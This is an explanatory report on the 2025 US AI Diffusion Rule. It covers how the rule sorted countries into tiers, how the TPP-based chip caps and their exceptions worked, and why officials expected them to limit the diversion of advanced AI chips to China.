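# Country Tiers and Chip Caps in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule as Judgments of Diversion Risk

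## What is chip diversion, and how did the US control AI chips before 2025?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that limited how many advanced artificial intelligence chips most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, adversaries could buy almost none, and a large middle tier, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and India, faced caps on imports. BIS set the caps partly because it feared diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up serving China or another adversary. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it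 would rescind the rule.

### Why governments treat AI chips as strategic

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model requires. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market, sells the best-known ones, such as the H100. US regulations call these chips "advanced computing integrated circuits" and define them by performance measures, chiefly total processing performance (TPP), the unit BIS later used for the caps.

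US officials set out to control large clusters of these chips, because developers train the largest models on many thousands of them wired together in a data centre. A handful is of little concern to a government. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security even asked industry for chips that nobody could combine in large numbers, such as a sealed set of up to 256 AI chips with only a very slow link to anything outside it. It suggested exempting such products from the controls. The bureau's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also singles out data centres of 10 megawatts or more for extra scrutiny.

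The security case for controlling AI chips rests on what large models might do. The AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The bureau's May 2025 guidance is more specific about China, describing its military as already using advanced chips to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

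This is partly a claim about present use and partly a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) says that if AI becomes the central strategic technology of the coming years, US officials want the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the means to develop the most capable systems. Readers who doubt that AI will become so important will find the whole system of controls excessive, whatever the risk of diversion.

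### Three forms of diversion

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip from the buyer, place or use the US government approved to one it did not. Concern about diversion long predates AI chips. A Bureau of Industry and Security compilation (2012) includes advice, first issued in August 2011, on how exporters could avoid losing goods to unlawful buyers through transshipment, the routing of cargo through a third country.

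The simplest form of diversion is physical re-export, in which a company in a permitted country receives the chips and then ships them to China or sells them to someone who does. The warning signs for sellers in the May 2025 guidance include a customer who never bought such chips before the controls began in October 2022, a home address on an order far too big for personal use, a freight forwarder named as the final recipient, and a data centre without the power or cooling to run the servers it has ordered.

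A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in a third country, which orders them for a data centre there. The chips stay at the declared address, so the seller has to find out who owns the buyer to detect this. That is why US rules refer so often to the headquarters of a customer's "ultimate parent company". Carnegie reports that US officials worried about Chinese institutions using shell companies to build data centres in countries that could still import chips.

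There is also remote access, which means using chips over a network, for example by renting them from a cloud provider. The US government may have approved both the owner and the location of the chips, but the chips do work for somebody else. Export law is poorly suited to this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export, in its main sense, as an actual shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another, and no chip crosses a border when a developer in China logs on to a server in the Gulf.

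Much remote access has therefore been lawful, so "diversion" is a loose term for it. Officials grouped it with smuggling because a Chinese developer can train a model either way. But the difference matters for policy because a cloud provider can cut off a customer, while the United States is unlikely to recover a chip that has reached China.

### Licences, country groups and the reach of US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. Its basic tool is the licence, a permission that an exporter must obtain before a particular transaction. BIS's *What is a reexport?* explains how a company determines whether it needs one. The company looks up the item's classification number on a control list, checks that classification against the destination country, and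 then considers who will use the item and for what. An order can pass the destination check and still need a licence because of the customer. A licence exception lets the exporter proceed without applying if the transaction meets the exception's conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into lists called country groups, which are in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A consists mostly of members of international export control arrangements, but it also has two columns, A:5 and A:6, for countries that BIS treats more favourably. Group D contains countries of concern, with a column for each kind of concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are all in D:5. A country can be in both groups. Israel, for instance, is in D:4 and A:6.

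US jurisdiction extends to chips outside the United States, including some that were never there. It covers US-origin goods wherever they are, foreign goods in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value (normally 25%), and certain foreign goods made with US technology or in plants built with it. The last category matters for AI chips because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's. A trader in Dubai who sells Nvidia servers to a buyer in Shenzhen needs permission from the US government, even though neither party is American. If the trader sells without it, BIS can fine the firm or bar it from receiving US exports.

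Two countries can face the same licence requirement and have very different access to chips, because approval depends on the review policy, the standard that officials apply to an application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they have a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Case-by-case review has no default, and a policy of denial leaves even less room for approval than a presumption of denial.

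### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of these chips and of computers containing them, and also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. In January 2023 BIS extended the controls to Macau, citing its status as a special administrative region of China and the risk that items could be diverted from there to the mainland.

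BIS took the larger step in October 2023. It tightened the technical definition of restricted chips, which an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said would now cover Nvidia's H800. It also required a licence for advanced chips going to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists 22 countries that this added beyond the arms-embargoed ones, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Moldova.

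The stated purpose was to address "diversion concerns" from these countries to China and Macau. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in the same passage that the countries were in those groups because of national security concerns, missile proliferation or arms embargoes. The UAE, for example, was in D:4, the missile technology column. BIS was using lists it kept for other purposes as a proxy for the risk that chips would be diverted to China, so the lists could only match that risk loosely. Malaysia and Singapore, both large trading hubs, are not in Group D, and an ordinary buyer there still needed no licence.

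Applications for the newly covered countries outside D:5 had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case the presumption was denial. BIS expected only about 200 extra applications a year from the revised requirements. Even with a presumption of approval, licences could be slow, and Carnegie describes months of negotiation before the United States granted some for the UAE. During those months the Emirati technology company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and entered a partnership with Microsoft. The licence requirement gave Washington bargaining power, but the delay frustrated most of the parties.

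The 2023 rule also required exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, even if the buyer was in a country where the sale would not otherwise need one. BIS explained that without this requirement, Chinese companies might set up cloud or data servers abroad and keep training AI models there.

BIS only asked for public comments on customers' remote access to chips in someone else's data centre. Such access was still largely unrestricted in May 2025. Under guidance issued that month, suppliers might need a licence if they knew both that a cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Renting chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary commercial model did not meet that test.

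### India's position before 2025

Unlike the two Gulf states, India was exempt from the 2023 licence requirement because it was not in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, the groups to which the requirement applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security had removed India from D:2, D:3 and D:4 after a bilateral understanding of November 2010, and the country groups as of November 2024 show it in no Group D column. The Bureau's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) later moved India to A:5, which would have exempted it from the chip requirement even if it had still been in D:4.

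The exemption covered India as a destination but not every buyer there. A Chinese company's Indian subsidiary needed a licence, just as it would have in France or Japan.

This history helps to explain why the January 2025 rule affected the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India so differently. BIS extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, then eased it for favoured buyers. Emirati and Saudi importers had already been subject to a licence requirement for more than a year, so the rule changed the terms of an existing restriction. Indian importers would have faced both a new licence requirement and a cap.

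### From release to rescission, January to May 2025

- 13 January: BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect the same day. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.
- 15 January: The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the text, and BIS invited comments until 15 May.
- 16 January: A companion rule on checks by chip manufacturers took effect, as the law firm Covington recorded, with compliance due from 31 January.
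- 20 January: Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president.
- 13 May: BIS announced the rescission in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and said that a regulation formalising it would follow. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. As Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explained, the chip controls went back to their position of December 2024, which left the licence requirement for the UAE and Saudi Arabia in place and India without one.

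## How did the rule sort countries into tiers?

The 2023 controls started from a list of countries of concern. The AI Diffusion Rule instead required a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up a short list of allies, which it exempted, and used an existing list of arms-embargoed countries to identify adversaries, which still faced a presumption of denial. Every country on neither list fell into the middle tier and was subject to caps.

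### The four steps

The rule first required a licence for chip exports, re-exports and transfers inside a country "to or within any destination worldwide". The requirement covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also had a high performance density, meaning a lot of computing power for their size. An H100, at roughly 15,800, was far above either threshold. BIS widened its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to match, replacing references to particular country groups with "worldwide". It also extended an existing exception to all countries outside the bottom tier, so that chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres mostly escaped the new requirement.

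BIS then created an exception for buyers in the United States and 18 allies: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Sellers could ship any quantity to these countries without a licence once the buyer had signed a certificate on how it would use the chips. They had to send the certificate to BIS only for buyers receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100-equivalents. If a transaction did not qualify for the exception, the seller had to apply for a licence, and officials would presume approval.

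The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. The State Department decides which countries are under a US arms embargo, and its list prevails if the BIS table differs. The bottom tier therefore included Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Central African Republic as well as China and Russia. Law firms' lists of the tier differed slightly. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) omits Burma, although it is in D:5, and Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) includes Cyprus, which is outside the group.

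The last step set a cap for each remaining country. Officials would presume approval of a licence until the chips licensed to a country reached its cap, and would then follow a policy of denial. To get chips outside the cap, buyers could use the low-volume exception for small orders, and data centre companies could apply to become validated end users. A manufacturing exception also let private companies receive chips without a licence in order to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train models on them. Companies controlled by a foreign government could not use this exception.

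### A middle tier of leftovers

BIS placed every destination except Macau, the countries in D:5 and the listed allies in the middle tier, which therefore held well over a hundred countries. It stated two criteria for the allies, their safeguards against diversion and their usefulness as partners in AI, but did not show how any country met or failed them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published no finding on the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India. The rule's preamble, where BIS explained its reasoning, refers to Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in "a range of uncontrolled destinations" but does not name the destinations. All three countries were in the middle tier because BIS had not assigned them to another tier.

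The middle tier was very mixed. It included Switzerland and Poland, which belong to all four of the international export control arrangements that BIS tracks in Country Group A. It also included Israel and Singapore, as well as Yemen, which is in Group D but not in D:5. Because the tier was so broad, a government placed in it could learn little about how Washington rated that government's record. Officials could have put a country there because they seriously suspected it, or simply because they had decided to keep the list of allies short.

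BIS left closer judgments about individual countries until companies applied for national validated status. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, an applicant might face extra requirements depending on the security and foreign policy risks of its location. Officials could also seek commitments from the host government before approving the company. The sorting into tiers included no judgment specific to the UAE, though one might have emerged from such an application.

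The rule also provided for a public list of countries that qualified for a higher cap by giving government-to-government assurances. The list was empty when BIS published the rule, and it was still empty in late July 2025, according to the copy in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). A listed country would still not have been treated as an ally, because the same licensing policy would have applied up to the larger cap.

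The word "tier" does not appear in the preamble or in the provisions that sort countries. BIS referred to destinations "listed in paragraph (a)" of a supplement and to "all other destinations". Lawyers and commentators added the tier labels, and they did not all number them the same way. Perkins Coie calls the capped countries Tier 2 and the embargoed ones Tier 3. Mayer Brown also describes three tiers, but its Group 2 is the embargoed countries and its Group 3 is the rest. The name "middle tier" is convenient but suggests that BIS had ranked these countries.

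### The headquarters test

A chip's treatment depended on the locations of the buyer's site, the buyer's headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters. The exception for allies applied only if all three were in listed countries. They could be in different listed countries, so a Japanese company could buy freely for a site in Spain. Officials would apply the bottom tier's presumption of denial if any of the three was in Macau or a D:5 country.

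BIS had applied a headquarters test to Chinese and other D:5 companies since November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule applied a similar test to companies from every country outside the first tier, including Indian, Swiss and Emirati ones. It also moved the older test for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, companies wondered whether the older test had lapsed with it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the test for Chinese buyers remained in force.

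Suppose a company headquartered in Abu Dhabi, with no parent elsewhere, had wanted to install 10,000 H100s in a data centre it owned near Marseille. Under the 2023 controls it would have needed no licence, because France was not in Group D and the buyer was not from a D:5 country. Under the AI Diffusion Rule the seller would have had to apply for one. The exception for allies did not apply because the site was in a first-tier country but the owner was not from one. The regulation excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed countries from that exception. Perkins Coie reads it this way, although Mayer Brown's summary mentions only companies from embargoed countries as excluded. The order was also too large for the low-volume exception.

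It is less clear how officials would have judged the application. They would presume approval for exports to France under one provision, whoever the buyer was. Another provision applied the capped policy to exports to any company headquartered in a middle-tier country. The Marseille order fell under both, and the rule did not state which took precedence. It is also not obvious which country's cap the chips would have used up, because BIS planned to count chips by destination and France had no cap.

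Perkins Coie says the capped policy applied to "all other exports", meaning those not covered by either of the other two policies. Under that reading, the Emirati company would have had a presumption of approval. But the same overlap arises for a Chinese-owned data centre in France, where Mayer Brown reads the presumption of denial as applying regardless of destination. If ownership outweighs location for a Chinese company, it could also do so for an Emirati one. I expect the stricter reading would have appealed to officials worried about who controlled the chips, but BIS dropped the rule before sellers had to comply with it.

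The company could instead have applied for national validated status in France and received its chips outside any country cap. It could not have obtained universal validated status, which BIS reserved for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the first tier. A French company building in Abu Dhabi could not have used the exception for allies, because its site was outside the first tier, but it could have applied for universal status. A single approval would have let it build there and in other middle-tier countries, within limits on how much of its computing power it placed abroad.

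The test also covered some remote access. To use the exception for allies, buyers had to sign a certificate promising not to rent out the chips, without BIS's permission, for training the most advanced models on behalf of companies located or headquartered outside the first tier. A French cloud provider would have needed permission to train such a model on those chips for an Indian customer. The promise applied only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, which Perkins Coie put at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of early 2025. It did not apply to models whose developers had published them for anyone to download.

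BIS applied the headquarters test differently to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. A company headquartered in the first tier could use the licence exception to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to any site outside the bottom tier that met security standards. A US company could therefore have sent weights to its own data centre in Riyadh without a licence, but would still have needed authorisation for the chips to run them.

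### Two lists of trusted states

BIS kept the older country groups when it drew up the list of allies. For chips just below the new threshold, it retained the 2023 test, including the exemption for countries in A:5 or A:6, so those two columns remained a list of trusted states. In the February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the old groups and the new exceptions were both in force.

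The table compares the treatment of local buyers under the two lists, excluding those with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. Israel was in both A:6 and D:4, and the exemption that came with A:6 took precedence.

| Country | Place on the older list | Licence requirement for less powerful chips | Treatment of the most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A:6 | None | First tier |
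| India | A:5 | None | Middle tier |
| Switzerland and Poland | A:5 | None | Middle tier |
| Israel | A:6 and D:4 | None | Middle tier |
| Singapore | A:6 | None | Middle tier |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | D:4 | Yes, with an exception available | Middle tier |
| Yemen | Group D, but not D:5 | Yes, with an exception available | Middle tier |

Seventeen of the 18 allies came from A:5, and Taiwan came from A:6. BIS had split the A:5 countries, which it had previously trusted as a group, leaving Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland outside the first tier. It had also placed Taiwan above India, even though India was in A:5, the more favoured column. A:5 status has considerable practical value. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India* explained that India's addition let exporters use a licence exception to send certain military items to Indian government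 agencies.

There is a case for two lists. BIS explained that its earlier chip controls addressed the risk from even small numbers of chips reaching particular countries, while the new rule addressed clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Officials might reasonably trust a country with a few hundred chips, or with military equipment, but hesitate to let it have a hundred thousand chips.

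However, BIS partly mixed the two purposes. The AI Diffusion Rule revised the procedure by which exporters notify BIS before sending certain less powerful chips to China and other D:5 countries. Officials would now check whether the chips were for internal use by a company headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, evidently as a reassuring sign. An Indian or Israeli headquarters therefore counted in a buyer's favour under this procedure, even though it disqualified the same company from the rule's exception for allies.

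The companion rule on chip manufacturers, published a day after the AI Diffusion Rule, also used the older groups. BIS wanted manufacturers to rely on chip designers with a low risk of diversion. According to Perkins Coie, one condition for a designer to count as "authorized" was being located in Taiwan or in a country in A:1 or A:5. India is in both groups, so a designer there met that condition, although BIS had just placed India under a cap.

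## How much computing power did the caps allow?

The AI Diffusion Rule capped the chips BIS would license to each middle-tier country from 2025 to 2027 at 790 million TPP, the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A country could have hosted far more, because the cap did not cover small orders or the data centres of companies that BIS had approved in advance.

### Converting TPP into chips

A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it is processing:

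TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the semiconductor analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) multiply the chip's 8-bit speed, 1,978.9 trillion operations per second, by 8 and get the same result, 15,831, because the H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

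These speeds are for "dense" calculations, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for data in which the chip can skip many of the zeros, but those higher speeds don't count under the US regulations.

The cap of 790,000,000 TPP equals about 49,900 H100 chips at 15,831 TPP each. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds this to 50,000.

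TPP is a theoretical maximum. Patel and colleagues put the highest speed an H100 can sustain at more than 25% below its advertised speed. TPP also leaves out how fast a chip reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips, either of which can slow down a large cluster. BIS asked about memory speed when exporters notified it of certain less powerful chips bound for China, but the caps did not take memory speed into account.

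Chips below the control threshold did not count toward the caps. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the example of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay under the US limits. A middle-tier country could have imported any number of H20s without using up its cap.

The cap was large by the standards of earlier AI models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes it as more than double the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which took roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. That comparison holds for the number of chips but understates the difference in computing power. At about 5,000 TPP each, 25,000 A100s come to 125 million TPP, less than a sixth of the cap.

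BIS wrote that the cap would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". But a buyer running all 50,000 H100s in a single cluster at 40% of peak speed would have needed only about two months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount of training above which BIS began to control a model's weights. The cap could keep a country behind the frontier only if several buyers shared it, or if leading developers soon moved on to much larger clusters, which BIS expected them to do.

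### What newer chips did to the cap

Nvidia was already replacing the H100 when BIS published the rule. CSIS converts the cap into newer chips, using figures that imply a TPP of 36,000 for the B200 and 60,000 for the GB300. At those values, the cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed about 21,900 B200s or 13,200 GB300s.

BIS capped total computing power, not the number of chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so a country could buy fewer than half as many B200s and get the same total. CSIS nonetheless concludes that better hardware made the caps more restrictive and limited the computing power available to middle-tier countries. The same total also tended to get cheaper. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, while Patel and colleagues estimate that a company could use up a country's whole cap with about $1 billion of GB300s.

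The GB300 is a partial exception because its score depends on bit length. It reaches 60,000 only on 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running finished models. On the 16-bit numbers common in training, its speed corresponds to a score of about 40,000. A country that used its cap on GB300s would have had about a third less capacity for 16-bit work than one that bought H100s, but considerably more for running models at low precision. The B200 has roughly the same score at all three bit lengths.

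Under a fixed cap, middle-tier countries would have fallen further behind. CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, and calculates from it that the cap would have allowed only about 6,400 chips typical of 2027. First-tier buyers could have bought as many of these chips as they could afford. A Saudi developer trying to keep up with the largest American clusters would have been worse off each year, although a hospital in Riyadh could have run the same model in 2027 as in 2025 without using any more of the Saudi cap.

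### How BIS planned to count

The cap applied to the three years as a whole. If a country used all of it in 2025, BIS would license nothing more under the cap until 2028 unless it changed the rule.

Each application had to cover a single country, state the combined TPP of the chips, and include a purchase order or equivalent contract, which could be conditional on BIS granting the licence. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered, and licences would normally last a year. These requirements made it harder for a trader to reserve part of a country's cap without a real sale. BIS also promised to publish a running total for each country.

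The date from which exports counted toward the caps was slightly uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a web page for companies, gives 1 January 2025, while the rule's preamble gives the effective date, 13 January. Chips exported before 2025 did not count under either date.

A bigger problem was that exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. The preamble provided for counting exports from January, but an ordinary Indian buyer needed no licence until May, so a count of licences would have missed its earlier imports. Patel and colleagues called it an open question how companies would report such shipments. Indian buyers therefore had a few months to stock up, possibly without using any of India's cap. Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed licences, so BIS would have had a record of their purchases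 from the start.

BIS was also inconsistent about what it was counting. The regulatory text in AGORA describes the cap as a "permitted cumulative installed base", which would normally mean the chips in place in a country at a given time. Under the same paragraph, however, BIS measures progress towards the cap by adding up the TPP it has licensed to the country since the beginning of 2025. That total does not fall when chips break or leave the country, as an installed base would.

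The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that chips would stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The regulation repeats this for the separate limits on national validated end users but not for the country cap. Validated companies had to report such changes twice a year, so BIS could have kept track of what they had installed. The country cap provisions contain no similar reporting duty and no rule on whether BIS would stop counting a licence that expired unused.

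If a country had used its whole cap and a local company then resold 5,000 H100s abroad, the country could import no replacements under a count of licences. The preamble's approach would let it import another 5,000, even if the first 5,000 had gone to China. Counting licences was the safer method for a rule meant partly to prevent diversion, and it was the only method for which BIS had set out a procedure. Counting licences would have penalised countries whose chips wore out, but few chips bought in 2025 would have worn out by 2027.

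It is also unclear whether the cap applied to every buyer. The preamble extends the presumption of approval to buyers headquartered in the first tier, which would include a US company building in Abu Dhabi without validated status. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) mentions no such exemption from the policy of denial, and BIS told companies that chips licensed to a business without validated status would count against the host country's cap. The stricter reading makes more sense, because American companies would have had little reason to accept the limits that came with validated status if they could have obtained unlimited licences for Abu Dhabi without it.

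A government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%, to a maximum of 1,580 million TPP (about 100,000 H100-equivalents), by giving the United States assurances on export control and technology security. The White House included clean energy among the subjects of these arrangements. BIS could grant less than the full increase. A company that wanted more chips than the cap allowed could use its licence application to name officials with whom the United States might negotiate.

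### Small orders outside the cap

The low-volume exception let one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or 1,699 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. A buyer that took the full amount each year would have had about 5,100 H100s after three years. None of these chips counted against the country cap. The allowance covered fewer of the newer chips, about 750 B200s or 450 GB300s a year.

The buyer had to certify that the total it had received from all suppliers had not already reached its annual allowance. The seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping and notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. BIS would have learned of many smaller shipments only afterwards. The regulation defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips, so a group with ten subsidiaries shared one allowance. According to the preamble, buyers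 could not use the exception to purchase through distributors.

According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough for the exception, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The exception also relaxed the rules for the two Gulf states. An Emirati university had needed a licence for even one H100 since 2023, but under the exception it could have bought 1,699 a year without one.

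BIS set no limit on how many buyers in a country could use the exception. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying its full allowance, would have received slightly more in one year than the country cap allowed in three. Patel and colleagues call the exception a loophole because smugglers who already bought in small quantities could continue, although they would leave more of a paper trail. Someone who set up several companies with no visible common owner could have claimed an allowance for each, and the seller would have had only the buyers' certificates to rely on.

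### Data centre companies approved in advance

Data centre companies could get far more chips outside the cap by becoming validated end users. They needed the approval of BIS and three other government departments, and had to meet detailed security and reporting conditions. The owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company that operated them needed its own authorisation.

National validated status suited companies from middle-tier countries. Goujon and colleagues mention G42 in the UAE and Singtel in Singapore as possible applicants. An approved company could install chips in one country up to a limit that rose over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security expressed the limits in total processing performance (TPP). Each limit is a multiple of 15,825, which is close to the TPP of one H100, so officials evidently started from round numbers of chips.

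| Period | Limit per company in one country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
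| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These limits applied to the total computing power a company could have installed at a given time. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have added 20,000 in the first quarter of 2026. BIS estimated the size of the clusters needed to train the most advanced models and set the limits about 12 months behind that estimate. A company at its limit in 2027 would have had more than six times the computing power allowed under the whole country cap, and it could apply for the same amount in a second country.

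Several national validated end users could operate in the same country, each with its own limit. BIS did not cap the number of companies, so the total computing power allowed in a country depended on how many it was willing to approve. The host government might also have had to cooperate. One provision let US officials decide whether to seek its assurances, but another in AGORA made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility for companies from the middle tier. If either government withdrew from the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status.

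BIS set percentage limits for companies with universal validated status, which the large American cloud providers could seek. A company could place no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25% in all of them combined. Companies headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of their computing power there. The total included chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries. Because BIS measured it in TPP, a company could not get around the limits by sending its most powerful chips abroad.

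A company with 2 million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 140,000 of them in the UAE and 500,000 in the middle tier as a whole. To reach the 25% limit, it would have had to build in at least four middle-tier countries. Both limits rose with the company's total, so unlike the country cap, they grew with the industry. For every 100 H100-equivalents it installed in the UAE, a company needed at least 1,329 elsewhere.

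The White House estimated that the 7% provision would allow "hundreds of thousands of chips", but did not make clear whether it meant in one country or many. A company would have needed about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in total for 7% to equal even 100,000. The provision therefore allowed the most chips to the largest companies. Patel and colleagues expected all the major American cloud providers to meet the 50% and 75% requirements comfortably for several years. A smaller company that had concentrated its foreign investment in one place could have had more trouble, and CSIS judged that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the 7% limit.

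### How many chips could a Gulf state have hosted by 2027?

The rule set no overall maximum for a country, so an estimate depends on how many companies BIS approved and how large they were. The example below estimates the total for a Gulf state such as the UAE at the end of 2027. It assumes that the government gave assurances and received the full increase in its cap, that BIS approved two local companies as national validated end users, and that three American companies with universal status each had 2 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

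| Route | Assumed use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap | Doubled, and fully used | 100,000 |
| Low-volume exception | Ten unrelated buyers, each taking the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 | 51,000 |
| National validated end users | Two companies, each at the 2027 limit | 640,000 |
| Universal validated end users | Three companies, each with 7% of 2 million | 420,000 |
| Total | | 1,211,000 |

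The total of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 320,000 GB300s, is 24 times the basic country cap. It excludes chips that arrived before 2025, chips below the control threshold and chips covered by the manufacturing exception. It assumes that every chip was still in use, that no company had both kinds of validated status, and that the stricter reading of the cap applied to American companies without either status.

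The two kinds of validated company account for 88% of the total, so the result depends most on the assumptions about them. A third national company would have added 320,000 H100-equivalents. If each American company had been half as large, the total would have fallen by 210,000. The state would also have needed enough electricity and customers, and the companies would have had to choose to build there rather than elsewhere.

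The country cap mattered most where the US government withheld its approval. Without government assurances or validated companies, the same country could have hosted about 101,000 H100-equivalents, half of them through small orders.

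## Why did officials expect tiers and caps to limit diversion?

In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the country caps were meant to "limit the risk of diversion" and to encourage buyers to apply for validated status. BIS based its case on how it expected smugglers, buyers and governments to behave. It did not estimate how many chips smugglers had already diverted, or how many fewer they would obtain under the caps.

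### The argument in the preamble

BIS started from the premise that exporting advanced AI models, or the means to produce them, to any destination raised the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was validated and located in an allied country with a robust export control system. That premise alone would justify banning all such exports. But BIS also held that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign buyers obtained chips in large quantities, and that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

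Officials tried to reconcile these claims by regulating the number of chips, since a buyer with a few hundred could do useful work without coming close to training a leading model. BIS wanted the largest clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. It also saw a benefit in having the largest clusters and newest models spread in stages, which would give officials time to study the risks of each generation and developers time to prepare safeguards.

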